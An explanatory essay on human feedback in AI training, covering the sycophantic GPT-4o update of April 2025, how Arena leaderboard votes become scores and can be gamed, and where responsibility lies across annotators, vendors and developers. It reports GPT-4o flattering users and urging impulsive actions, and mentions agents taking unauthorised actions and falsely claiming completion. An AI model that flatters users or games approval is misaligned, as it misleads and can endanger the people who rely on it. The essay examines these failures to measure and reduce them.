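People who click thumbs up or thumbs down may feel differently from people who don't. Take the user whose friend forgot their birthday. Suppose 1,000 people see a reply that calls the friend selfish, and 300 love it while 700 find it slightly off. Another 1,000 see a reply that asks about other explanations, and 100 love it, 800 think it is fine and 100 dislike it. If one in ten people with strong feelings clicks and nobody else does, the first reply gets 30 thumbs up and no thumbs down, while the second gets ten of each. All of the first reply's ratings are positive, even though most people who saw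 it found it slightly off.

The effect on training depends on how much weight thumbs ratings get in the total reward. Suppose the developer's main reward is 0.6 for the reply that calls the friend selfish and 0.8 for the one that asks questions, and their thumbs scores are 1.0 and 0.5. If thumbs make up a fifth of the total, the questioning reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.68. At two-fifths, the reply that calls the friend selfish scores higher, 0.76 to 0.68, and training can then turn that modest difference into a strong tendency to give replies like it.

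### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to its longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy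 in check". The company called this an early assessment and gave no results from removing one change at a time, so nobody outside it can tell how much the ratings contributed.

Before a release, experienced model designers at OpenAI spend considerable time talking with the new model. Some said this one "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and its other tests generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, also seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model because of those users' positive signals, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

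The model passed the A/B test, but the test was a weak check on the thumbs signal because the model was trained partly to earn thumbs up and the test partly counted them. Testing the model on more users would have made the result more precise without revealing the problem.

Here a small team of known employees noticed a problem that was not apparent in the combined clicks of anonymous users. But the testers also knew the company's policy and had long conversations with the model, so we can't conclude from this episode that employment made the difference. Users noticed the problem too, and their feedback in the two days after the release helped OpenAI recognise it.

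OpenAI said that it would treat problems such as deception and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence against the release was testers' impressions. It began adding sycophancy tests, planned an optional trial phase in which users could comment directly, and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It kept using feedback from users but gave its testers more power to overrule that feedback.

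### How votes become scores

The best-known public voting site is Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. By mid-2026 the site had more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes, according to Arena.

Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, the same kind of formula that reward models use, except that each AI model gets one score for all its answers. On the conventional scale, the predicted chance that model A beats model B is

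P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, or at odds of 1.5 to 1, and B beats model C equally often. The formula predicts that A will beat C at odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, even if visitors have never compared them. A's score is about 70 points above B's and 141 above C's. A simple win rate would be less fair because a model could raise it by facing weak opponents.

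The leading models are so close that small errors can change their ranks. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on Arena's weekly standings, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points in the week of November 16–22, 2026. The models sharing 18th place had 1490, so the leader would be expected to beat any one of them only about 55% of the time. The models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of each other. Arena would need more than 100,000 votes between two models to establish a two-point lead from direct contests alone. It therefore publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, its estimate of the best and worst places consistent with the uncertainty in the scores.

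### What wins votes

Arena's voters are self-selected, so they aren't a representative sample of the public. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and topics popular on the site.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick became the best-known example in April 2025, after Meta entered a version customised to appeal to human voters. Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Surge AI reports that this version, when asked the time, avoided answering and produced bullet points, bold text and emojis.

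Surge AI also reviewed 500 of the site's votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer made up a line that Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*. But Surge sells feedback from selected annotators, so it benefits if public votes look unreliable. The 52% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often careful reviewers disagree with each other. If many of the answers were about equally good, two such reviewers would also disagree on nearly half of them.

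Arena tries to separate some of these influences from quality. In spring 2026, for example, it found that voters in one type of contest favoured the answer on the left. It corrected for this by adding a term to the formula, which in simplified form is

ln(odds that A wins) = quality of A − quality of B + c·x

Here x records whether A was on the left, and the votes determine c. If the left-hand answer wins 52% of contests between equally good models, c is 0.08, or about 14 points on Arena's scale. Developers of rankings can adjust for length and formatting in a similar way, and LMArena describes its work on "style and sentiment control". However, a correction for length may also remove credit for useful detail, and no such term can correct for a falsehood that nobody has measured.

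### The best of 27 private tests

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous labels. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 such variants from Meta shortly before the release of Llama 4, ten from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories. Arena published a score only if the developer released the model, so a developer could test many variants and release the one with the highest score.

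Part of that highest score is luck. Suppose a developer tests ten identical copies of a model, and each score has a margin of error of 21 points. On average, the highest-scoring copy will land about 16 points above the model's true level. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model and received scores of 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But this also means that noise alone could move a model several places.

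The two sides disagree about how much a developer can gain. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent gains from their simulation, about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena objected that the figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests, which would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. Even 11 points would have moved a model from joint 18th to about tenth in the November 2026 standings.

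New votes correct for luck, but a variant that voters actually prefer, for example because it uses more emojis, will keep its lead. Arena argued that helping developers find their best models is good, which is true only if the votes measure what makes a model good. Willison objected that Arena's first reply ignored the incentive to choose a model by its score and hide the other scores (Willison).

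Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Many of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks. Arena has since started selling detailed evaluations to the developers it ranks, and that business reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*).

A developer can also exploit luck by publicly releasing several near-copies of one model, since each has its own chance of a high score. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, showed that this can help the developer even if every voter is honest. They propose that developers rank their own models, and that when the votes contradict this ranking, all the models involved receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose two identical copies score 1060 and 1045. The developer can't know in advance which will be lucky, so half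 the time it ranks the wrong one first and both get 1045. The other half, both keep their scores. Its best score therefore averages 1052.5, no better than it could expect from a single copy.

### A few hundred coordinated votes

Organised voters could also change a ranking deliberately. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested this in a simulation, to avoid contaminating the real site. The simulation used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, and adding hundreds more was enough to improve a model's rank.

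A rough calculation shows why so few votes could matter on a site with millions. Suppose a model has won half of 5,000 contests against equally strong opponents. Another 200 wins would raise its win rate to about 52% and its score by about 13 points, which was the gap between seventh and 18th place in November 2026. The calculation assumes that the site counts all 200 votes, which its safeguards should make harder.

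Arena's developers worked on those safeguards with Huang and colleagues in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. The site already had bot protection, limits on how quickly people could vote, and a way to detect malicious users. The group proposed more measures, including logins, and concluded that the defences substantially raised the cost of an attack. These measures work mainly against people who cast many votes from few accounts, but hundreds of real fans who each vote a few times would be harder to distinguish from ordinary visitors.

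### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena has changed its methods considerably since the 2025 dispute. The main changes appear in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* and Arena's *Product Changelog*:

| Date | Change | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| September 17, 2025 | Removes votes from users with statistically abnormal patterns | Arbitrary voting |
| September 18, 2025 | Marks a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted since its release | Lucky private tests |
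| January 13, 2026 | Filters votes more consistently, including those where an answer revealed which model wrote it | Votes for a favourite brand |
| May 12, 2026 | Corrects for an answer's position and for a link to the developer of the model used earlier in the chat | Bias in a new type of contest |
| July 14, 2026 | Adds rankings that consider factual accuracy | Attractive falsehoods |
| October 8, 2026 | Adds an index of unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of completion by AI agents | Misconduct that voters may not notice |

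The last two changes matter most for alignment, because they measure things that a preference vote can easily miss.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers privately test several variants, with no fixed limit on the number, receive some of the conversation data, and withdraw a model before its rating has settled. Developers that offer a model on Arena before its general release must now confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, which addresses the problem with Maverick. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in contests when the official list had only 47.

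In July 2026 Arena introduced a system that ranks new models as soon as they are released, using reward models trained on visitors' past votes. Arena says it trained the image reward model on more than three million comparisons. The system is much faster than waiting for new votes, but its rankings probably reflect any stylistic preferences that past voters shared.

### What unpaid users can add

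Users ask about things that matter to them, and they know what they wanted from the answer. A test written in advance can't cover every new use. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o episode was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. To get closer to ordinary use, Arena has turned a tenth of its normal chat sessions into contests between two models since March 2026. These contests include the earlier conversation and tend to involve longer, harder requests and more coding.

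A large user base also covers languages and subjects for which a developer might struggle to recruit annotators, and it can reveal rare faults. Suppose a fault appears in one answer in 10,000. A team of 40 people who each read 50 answers a day would see it once every five days on average. If users receive 100 million answers a day, they will see it about 10,000 times a day, and if only 1% of them report it, the developer will still get about 100 reports a day. Employees or contracted experts can then investigate the reports.

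Users are also independent of the developer's instructions. InstructGPT's guidelines may have led its annotators to reward hedging, but a user who only wants to know what happens to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball can click thumbs down on a hedged answer. Even when users are wrong about facts, their votes can expose a bad guideline that every trained annotator follows. The votes protect the developer less once it trains its models to win the same users' approval.

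### Anonymous to whom?

A voter can be anonymous to the public even if the website's operator can link all the votes from their account. Arena has to link each user's votes somehow to remove users with abnormal voting patterns. The account can use a persistent pseudonym that doesn't reveal the person's legal identity.

If users have pseudonyms, the operator can use some of the same checks as for paid annotators, such as gold items and repeated pairs, and can limit how many votes one enthusiast contributes. Reputation makes misconduct harder if an account gains influence slowly and can lose it. Suppose a site counts an account's votes only after 20 trial votes. Someone using 20 accounts to get 200 counted votes would have to cast 600 in all, and would lose that work if the site removed the accounts.

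How an account earns its reputation matters as much as having one. If voters gain influence by agreeing with the majority, people who vote against a popular falsehood will lose influence. Scoring voters on questions with known answers (gold items) avoids this problem, but only for questions of fact. One person may also control several accounts, and a good reputation doesn't make voters representative or give them specialist knowledge. To add expertise, a site could confirm that an account belongs to a physician without publishing the physician's name. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures how much reputation improves votes on AI answers.

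Persistent accounts would also help with the problem in GPT-4o. To reward long-term satisfaction, a company has to connect a person's first reaction with what they think later. Two weeks after the conversation, it could ask the user with the forgetful friend whether the advice had helped. That requires keeping a record of a very personal conversation, so users should be able to refuse without losing the service.

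## Who is responsible when the feedback is wrong?

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have stopped taking their epilepsy tablets because they feel well. One possible reply congratulates them on listening to their body. Another warns that stopping suddenly can bring on seizures and urges them to ring their doctor today. An annotator working through a vendor picks the first reply because the guidelines rank a supportive tone above everything else. The label goes into a training set, and months later a new model trained on it congratulates a real user who has done the same thing.

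The annotator chose the label, but several other people could have prevented the harm. Each person's share of the responsibility depends on whether they knew what the label was for, wrote the rule behind it, or could have corrected it. The people penalized aren't always the ones who had that knowledge and control.

### From the annotator to the developer

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for *You Could Be Next* (2026), a report in The Verge and New York Magazine. One worker, given the pseudonym Katya in the report, joined several hundred people writing ideal answers and rubrics for Mercor. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client" and never told Katya what the project was for. Other workers reviewed the finished work.

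Those reviewers are often contractors too. On OpenAI's projects, some of which can include more than ten thousand contractors, some people's job is to check other contractors' work, as Cox found when reporting on the dismissals for AI use. A typical vendor chain therefore looks roughly like this:

| Link in the chain | Knew the purpose? | Wrote the rule? | Could correct the label? | Likely penalty |
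|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Often only the task itself | Usually not, though specialists may write rubrics | Before submitting it | Loses the project |
| Reviewer | Probably little more | No | If this item comes up for review | Loses the project |
| Vendor | Knows the client and whatever the client shares | Sets time limits, training and conduct rules | Until delivery, and afterwards by warning the client | Loses the contract |
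| Developer | Yes | Usually writes or approves the guidelines | Before training, and afterwards by retraining | Lawsuits, fines and lost users |

The guideline usually matters far more than any one annotator. Suppose a training set has 100,000 labels. An annotator who contributes 1,000 of them and carelessly gets 1% wrong adds ten bad labels. A guideline that leads everyone to choose the dangerous reply on 1% of pairs adds 1,000 bad labels, all pushing the model in the same direction. The developer also decides how much weight to give the labels, how to test the finished model and whether to release it. Most of the responsibility for the epilepsy label therefore belongs to the developer.

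The annotator would deserve more of the blame if the guidelines had put safety first and the annotator hadn't read them. If the annotator had read them but knew nothing about epilepsy, then somebody assigned the task to the wrong person. Such poor assignments may be common. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which represents people who work for Google's parent company and its contractors, and the campaign group TechEquity. 87% of respondents said they were regularly given tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. A union's survey may attract people with complaints, but even half that figure would be a serious problem.

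Penalties can fall on the wrong party. Dzieza describes a retail specialist whose job was to write requests that a model would fail. The time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. The specialist turned off the monitoring software and asked two chatbots for help, which the data companies strictly forbid. A vendor that discovered this would probably have removed the specialist, even though cutting the time had made the breach much more likely.

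Developers also face penalties. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports on lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's sycophancy contributed to several users' suicides. But a court would find it very hard to trace such a harm to a particular label, and the developer holds most of the records that might help.

### Staff, contractors and users compared

The chain is shorter when the developer employs its annotators, and shorter still when the feedback comes from anonymous users:

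| | Salaried staff | Vendor contractors | Anonymous users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the purpose? | The developer, and usually the annotator | The developer and partly the vendor | The developer |
| Who writes the rule? | The developer | The developer and the vendor | Nobody, but the developer decides what a click counts for |
| Who can correct a label? | The annotator or a colleague | The reviewer, vendor or developer | The developer, by filtering or reweighting |
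| Who can lose something? | The employee and the developer | All four links | Almost only the developer |

Responsibility can be clearer when feedback is anonymous, even though individual mistakes can't be traced. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, nobody could sensibly blame the users who had clicked thumbs up, since they had never agreed to train a safe model. OpenAI had chosen to reward those clicks and then to release the result. When a developer uses vendor contractors, it can usually identify more of the people involved, at least through the vendor, but each party can blame another. The annotator can say they followed the guideline, the reviewer that they checked for AI use, the vendor that it delivered what the client ordered, and the developer that it relied on experts.

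Employing annotators removes the vendor from this list and makes it easier to find the person who made a mistake, explain it and ask whether the guideline caused it. A developer could get much of the same benefit from a vendor by requiring a named contact for each project and a way to ask questions after delivery.

### When a developer hands over only the blame

A developer that overrules its annotators whenever it likes remains responsible for what they produce. A developer that defers to experts, or to a representative public, can say that it had good reason not to interfere. Coyne warns that a developer might say this while still overruling its annotators at will. Responsibility then appears to move to the experts or the public, although the developer has kept most of the control. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", adapting the term "agency laundering" from the philosophers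 Rubel, Castro and Pham.

The charge applies only if the company told outsiders that other people's judgment was decisive and also kept the power to select, instruct or overrule those people. InstructGPT meets only the second condition. OpenAI's researchers selected and instructed the annotators, but they also wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", and by proxy to those of OpenAI as an organisation, so readers knew whom to hold responsible.

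Suppose OpenAI had run the same process but announced that 40 independent experts had found the model's answers safe. That announcement would have been responsibility laundering, but nobody could detect it by looking at the labels, because they would have been the same. An outsider would need to know how OpenAI chose the experts and what happened when they disagreed with the company.

OpenAI's later public consultation on its Model Spec is harder to judge. The company reported that it had set aside some of the proposed changes, which is a good defence, but the name "collective alignment" could lead a casual reader to think the participants had more power than they did. The risk of misleading people is probably greater with experts, because "physicians reviewed our medical answers" makes good advertising. That claim should count for little unless the physicians could mark an answer as unsafe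 and the developer then had to fix it or explain why it hadn't.

Coyne is less convincing in suggesting that deferring to annotators disperses the developer's responsibility. Blaming one party doesn't make another less to blame. A pharmacist who carelessly approves a dangerous dose is at fault, and so is the developer that chose the pharmacist, framed the question and released the model without a second check. Coyne partly accepts this, noting that it may be better to leave responsibility with developers so that somebody is still accountable for the harm.

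### Musk's tutors and "woke ideology"

Salaried annotators can learn a complicated policy and answer for how they apply it, but their income depends on the company whose product they judge. This dependence matters a lot when they decide whether the product is fair or safe to release, but little when they check a tax rate, which anyone can look up.

In early 2025, Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'* described xAI's instructions to its annotators, drawing on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. The company used prompts on questions such as whether it is possible to be racist against white people. In its training material, it told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", and defined wokeness partly as being "actively attentive to important societal facts and issues". Because that definition doesn't describe an obvious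 fault, a tutor applying it would probably have to guess what Elon Musk would dislike.

Annotators who follow these instructions apply the owner's judgment. A company is entitled to ask for that on questions of style. For politically controversial questions, Coyne recommends letting a representative group of the public decide, because the answers affect everyone and reasonable people disagree about them. On that view, xAI's employees were the wrong people to settle such questions, however careful they were, as any other developer's employees would be.

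A tutor who thought the instructions were biased would have had to tell their employer. xAI later dismissed at least 500 tutors. Nothing suggests that it did so because of their political judgments, but the dismissals reminded the remaining staff how easily they could lose their jobs.

Contractors are not obviously more independent than employees. xAI could have sent the same instructions through a vendor, and a contractor who objected might have lost the work sooner and with less notice. In either case, someone with an interest in the annotator's judgments can end the annotator's income. Accountants who audit the companies that pay them face a similar conflict, which audit rules are meant to limit but not eliminate.

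A developer could do something similar. The personnel department could know who each annotator is while the product team sees only a pseudonym. Annotators who judge safety could report to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the release date, and the company could keep dissenting labels instead of overwriting them. These measures wouldn't make staff independent enough to judge whether the company should exist or sell the product, but they would make it easier for staff to report that an answer is dangerous.

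### What happened to people who spoke up

Before the GPT-4o release, some of OpenAI's own testers said the model felt slightly off. As employees, they could speak directly to the people in charge, which few contractors can do, but they couldn't block the release, and the company went ahead with it.

In May 2023 Ed Stackhouse, who rated answers from Google's Bard chatbot for the vendor Appen, wrote to the US Congress that tight time limits for raters could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. Appen dismissed him and several other raters within weeks. The Alphabet Workers Union called the dismissals retaliation, which the timing suggests but doesn't prove.

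Two cases are too few to show whether employees or contractors raise concerns more often, and successful warnings may never become public. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey of annotators, 74% worried that AI would help spread disinformation and 54% worried about surveillance, but these are worries about the industry rather than reports of particular faults. In a future survey, it would be more useful to ask respondents whether they had ever seen a dangerous guideline or answer, whom they told, and what changed.

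### The client without a name

Annotators who don't know who the client is can't warn it. According to Dzieza, even workers who discover the client's identity aren't allowed to tell anyone, including their colleagues. Under one Mercor agreement, they may say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Some are so afraid of breaking these terms that they make up substitutes for project code names in online forums, calling a project named Raven "Poe", for example.

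Secrecy has legitimate uses. A rival could learn a lot from a list of the tasks a developer is buying, and a test loses its value if the questions leak. But suppose the annotator in the epilepsy example is a nurse who sees that the guideline is dangerous. The nurse can tell a project supervisor. If the supervisor ignores the warning, the nurse can't go to the developer or find out whether colleagues on other projects have the same guideline, and may risk being fired for asking a journalist or an outside doctor for help.

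Fear of removal also discourages people from reporting small problems. Another Mercor worker, whom Dzieza calls Chris, sometimes saw a colleague mention on Slack that a difficult task had run over its time limit. The next day the colleague would be gone. Chris began reading instructions with the monitoring software switched off to look faster, and finished overdue tasks unpaid. Companies say that this software keeps accurate records of hours and catches people who use AI, but here it recorded less time than Chris worked. A manager who trusted the figures would underestimate how long the task took and might cut the limit again.

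Waiting for work adds to the pressure. Dzieza quotes a worker who, after an evening announcement of new tasks, wanted to know how long they would last and "whether I can sleep or not". Workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity earned a median of $15 an hour, far below Mercor's average. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. More than half of those who had a time estimate for each task felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. Workers in these conditions have good reason to submit a label they doubt instead of spending more time on it.

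Projects can also end before anyone has learned from their mistakes. Mercor paused Katya's project after two days and cancelled it a few days later. In November 2025 it told thousands of contractors that Musen, a large project for Meta, was ending because of "project scope changes". Business Insider reported that it soon offered them similar work at lower pay. When a project closes, its annotators may lose the channel in which they discussed hard cases. If the developer finds a bad label six months later, it may have no easy way to ask the person who gave it. Paying a few annotators from each project to answer questions afterwards would cost little compared with collecting the data.

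### Employee or independent contractor?

Employment status affects whether annotators can safely complain. US labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, but it excludes independent contractors. Employed annotators who jointly protest that a time limit is too short therefore have some protection from dismissal, which the law generally doesn't give contractors.

Many annotators dispute their status as independent contractors. Workers sued Scale AI in December 2024 and Surge AI in May 2025, alleging misclassification. Both companies are based in San Francisco. Under California's usual test, a worker is an employee unless the company can show that it doesn't control how the person works, that the work lies outside its usual business, and that the person has an established trade in the same kind of work. Some professional services are exempt.

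Labels are a vendor's main product, and software that tracks work to the second looks a lot like control. A generalist who works full time on one vendor's tasks would therefore seem to have a good case for being classed as an employee. The case would be weaker for a radiologist who has a practice and marks scans for five hours a week.

The test for employee status may also lower the quality of feedback. The more closely a vendor trains and supervises its annotators, the more they look like employees, so a vendor that wants to avoid paying for benefits has a reason to train and supervise them less. Clearer legal status could remove that incentive, even if it didn't improve the labels in any other way.

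### One vendor, three rivals

In April 2026 Mercor was placing experts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). Vendors that serve competitors must keep each customer's plans secret from the others. A vendor's managers may know that one developer is buying thousands of tasks on loan agreements, which would help them sell the same thing to its rival. Confidentiality terms reduce the risk that contractors will pass on such information, but they also mean that contractors may work for two rivals without knowing it.

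The conflict of interest is worse when an AI developer owns part of the vendor. Meta's stake in Scale AI raised the risk of leaks to Meta, but a part-owned vendor could also give its owner's rivals less experienced annotators or slower service. There is no evidence that Scale has done this, but a customer would find it hard to notice because label quality is difficult to measure.

A shared vendor creates a different risk for the public. If one group of annotators learns a mistaken rule about epilepsy and labels data for three developers, all three models could repeat the mistake, and a user who checked one chatbot against another would find that they agreed. Developers could look for such mistakes by comparing a sample of labels from two unrelated vendors, though each developer would probably want to keep the results to itself.

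Vendors have a further conflict of interest when they check their own work, because they could lose the customer if they report a high error rate. An outside reviewer whose pay doesn't depend on the result would be more credible. That reviewer should also examine the developer's guideline, because a vendor has little reason to tell an important client that its rule is bad.

### Project Lily and the people in the chats

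The label in the epilepsy example began with a user's message, and users have an interest in who reads their messages. In September 2026 Cox revealed that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read and rate real ChatGPT conversations under the name Project Lily. The contractors, who sometimes saw whole conversations, critiqued the replies, partly to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human. This work is useful, especially after the GPT-4o episode, but one person who works with the prompts thought users had no idea a contractor might be reading what they wrote.

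The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can still get through. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that reviewers can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows past uses and where the person may live. On the page for its filtering model, OpenAI warns that the model can miss uncommon identifiers. If 300 contractors each read 40 chats a day, a filter that leaves an identifying detail in only one chat in 200 would still let 60 such chats through every day.

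Removing personal details from chats to protect users' privacy can make the labels worse. Physicians in HealthBench disagreed about twice as often when a prompt lacked context, and a reviewer who can't see that a user has epilepsy may approve advice that is dangerous for that person. A developer therefore can't protect privacy just by deleting more details. It could also ask users for permission to show their chats to reviewers, and reserve the most personal conversations for a small, trained group under strict access rules. Those rules might be easier to enforce with salaried staff, but employees, like contractors, are still strangers to a user who expected privacy.

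Companies differ in how clearly they tell users that people may read their chats. Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats. Anthropic says it uses human review for users who have opted in, after removing account identifiers. Constantin reports that when 404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users this, the company did not answer, and pointed to a help page only after publication.

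European law makes the developer responsible for telling users that their data will be shared. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that a company or authority collecting personal data must tell people about later recipients when it collects the data, even if those recipients couldn't identify them. The case did not concern OpenAI, but the reasoning suggests that hiding usernames from contractors would not excuse the company from informing users. Italy's regulator had already fined OpenAI €15 million in a separate case, €9 million of it for processing data without an adequate legal basis.

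Reading real conversations may create another duty. A Project Lily contractor who reads the conversation about the epilepsy tablets can mark the congratulatory reply as bad, which may protect future users. The contractor can't contact this user, but OpenAI may be able to link the conversation to an account. A developer that asks people to read real conversations should give them a quick way to report that someone may be in danger, and decide in advance who will act on the report.

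## Can an outsider check where the feedback came from?

Outsiders usually can't check where the feedback came from. A company can trace a preference label to the person who gave it, the guideline they followed and anyone who later changed it, but only if it recorded these details at the time. Outsiders rarely see those records. Some of the most open records come from research projects that used online crowds, while companies publish very little about their own teams.

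### Nine fields for one disputed label

An audit trail is a set of records that lets a reviewer trace a label to its annotator, instructions and checks. Suppose a second annotator judged the two replies to the user who had stopped taking epilepsy tablets, and the training file shows only that the congratulatory reply beat the warning. The annotator seems to have made a dangerous mistake. A full record might look like this:

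| Field | Entry | What a reviewer couldn't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The message and both replies, exactly as the annotator saw them | Whether the annotator knew the tablets were for epilepsy |
| Annotator number | 4417 | Whether the same person made similar choices elsewhere |
| Relevant qualification | Nurse, confirmed by the vendor | Whether the annotator should have known the danger |
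| Instruction version | 3.2, which puts a supportive tone first | Whether the rule was at fault |
| Time | March 14, 10:02 to 10:06 | Whether the annotator rushed |
| Tools allowed | Web search, but no chatbots | Whether the annotator could have looked up the risk |
| Original label | The warning is better | That the annotator got it right |
| Review | Reviewer 208 reversed the label, citing the rule on tone | Who changed the label, and why |
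| Final decision | The congratulatory reply is better | Which label went into training |

The nurse chose the safe reply, and the reviewer correctly applied a bad rule. A developer that kept only the final label might dismiss the nurse and leave the rule in place.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They distinguish five causes of bad labels, which need different remedies. An annotator who ignored clear instructions needs feedback or retraining. Instructions that left the answer open need rewriting. The item may lack a fact needed to judge it, for instance because a privacy filter removed the word "epilepsy". The answer may depend on the annotator's values. Or the wrong kind of annotator may have given it, such as a chatbot when the developer wanted a person.

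An outsider who sees only the final labels can't tell which of these causes applies. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which annotation managers blamed widespread disagreement on annotators' mistakes and refused to pay many of the annotators, although the tasks were probably at fault. The nurse's case doesn't fit any of the five causes well, because the rule was clear but dangerous.

An auditor can find patterns by comparing many records. Suppose a developer has 2,000 labels on replies to people who have stopped taking a medicine, half made under version 2 of the guidelines and half under version 3. Annotators chose the congratulatory reply, which is dangerous, 40 times under version 2 and 310 times under version 3. If the records didn't include version numbers, the auditor would see only that 17.5% of the labels favored the dangerous reply, and might suspect careless annotators. Version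 numbers would show that the rate rose from 4% to 31% when the guidelines changed. Annotator IDs would then show whether the same people had changed their choices or the vendor had brought in new people.

The record should include the item as the annotator saw it, because small changes in presentation can affect the answer. One researcher told Harvey and colleagues about a project in which crowd workers judged whether websites' terms of service were clear. Removing the web formatting risked losing bold type and font sizes, but keeping it could make the text harder to read. Published studies rarely discuss such choices.

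Even a complete record can list only the tools the nurse was allowed to use. It can't show whether the nurse secretly used others, or how much one label changed the model. A company could also alter the record after something went wrong. To make that harder, it could compute a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the contents, and give the code to an outside body before training begins.

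### Which arrangements keep such records?

Any arrangement with lasting accounts could supply most of the nine fields. What outsiders can see depends much more on the decision to publish:

| Arrangement | Fields it could supply | What outsiders have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried staff | All nine, within one company | Very little, apart from leaks such as xAI's instructions to its tutors |
| Vendor team | All nine, divided between vendor and developer | Mostly general descriptions |
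| Contracted experts | All nine | In HealthBench, each physician's marks, but not the physician's specialty |
| Paid crowd | All nine, if someone tests or confirms qualifications | In PRISM, each person's ratings and a pseudonymous profile |
| Unpaid users and voters | Item, account number, time and original label | Some of the votes from public sites such as Arena |

Employing annotators makes it easier to keep records about them but gives the employer no reason to publish those records. PRISM recruited strangers online, yet anyone can compare their ratings with the background and values they described. No developer appears to have published as much about the annotators it employs.

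In most preference datasets, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, outsiders can see the prompt, the answers and the label, and often a timestamp. Annotator numbers are less reliably available. Datasets usually leave out how long people had been working, what they had read earlier and when they took breaks, and often omit how the vendor assigned tasks. Even with millions of labels, an outsider therefore couldn't test the two researchers' suggestion that distress changes annotators' preferences.

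### What can researchers learn from public datasets?

To compare experts with a crowd, an outsider has to know which group gave each label, and both groups must have judged the same items. Jha found that two well-known datasets did not meet these conditions. HelpSteer2 came with combined scores and no annotator identities, a problem that better record-keeping would have helped with. PRISM has one participant per conversation, so no two people rated the same item, and it would have needed a different design to support the comparison.

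In November 2026, Narayanan reported checking 13 datasets used to test LLM judges. The eight criteria included separate groups of annotators, items labeled by both groups, individual labels, and at least three people from each group per item. Only SummEval allowed an item-by-item comparison of two groups. Data from the WMT translation competition had too few crowd ratings of each passage for that, but allowed a comparison of whole systems.

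The other datasets failed. ChaosNLI, a collection of judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, gives the number of people who chose each answer but no annotator IDs. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 include only the three of up to five annotators who agreed most, which makes annotators look more consistent than they were. Narayanan's description of HelpSteer2 differs from Jha's, perhaps because Narayanan examined the current files while Jha cited the original paper.

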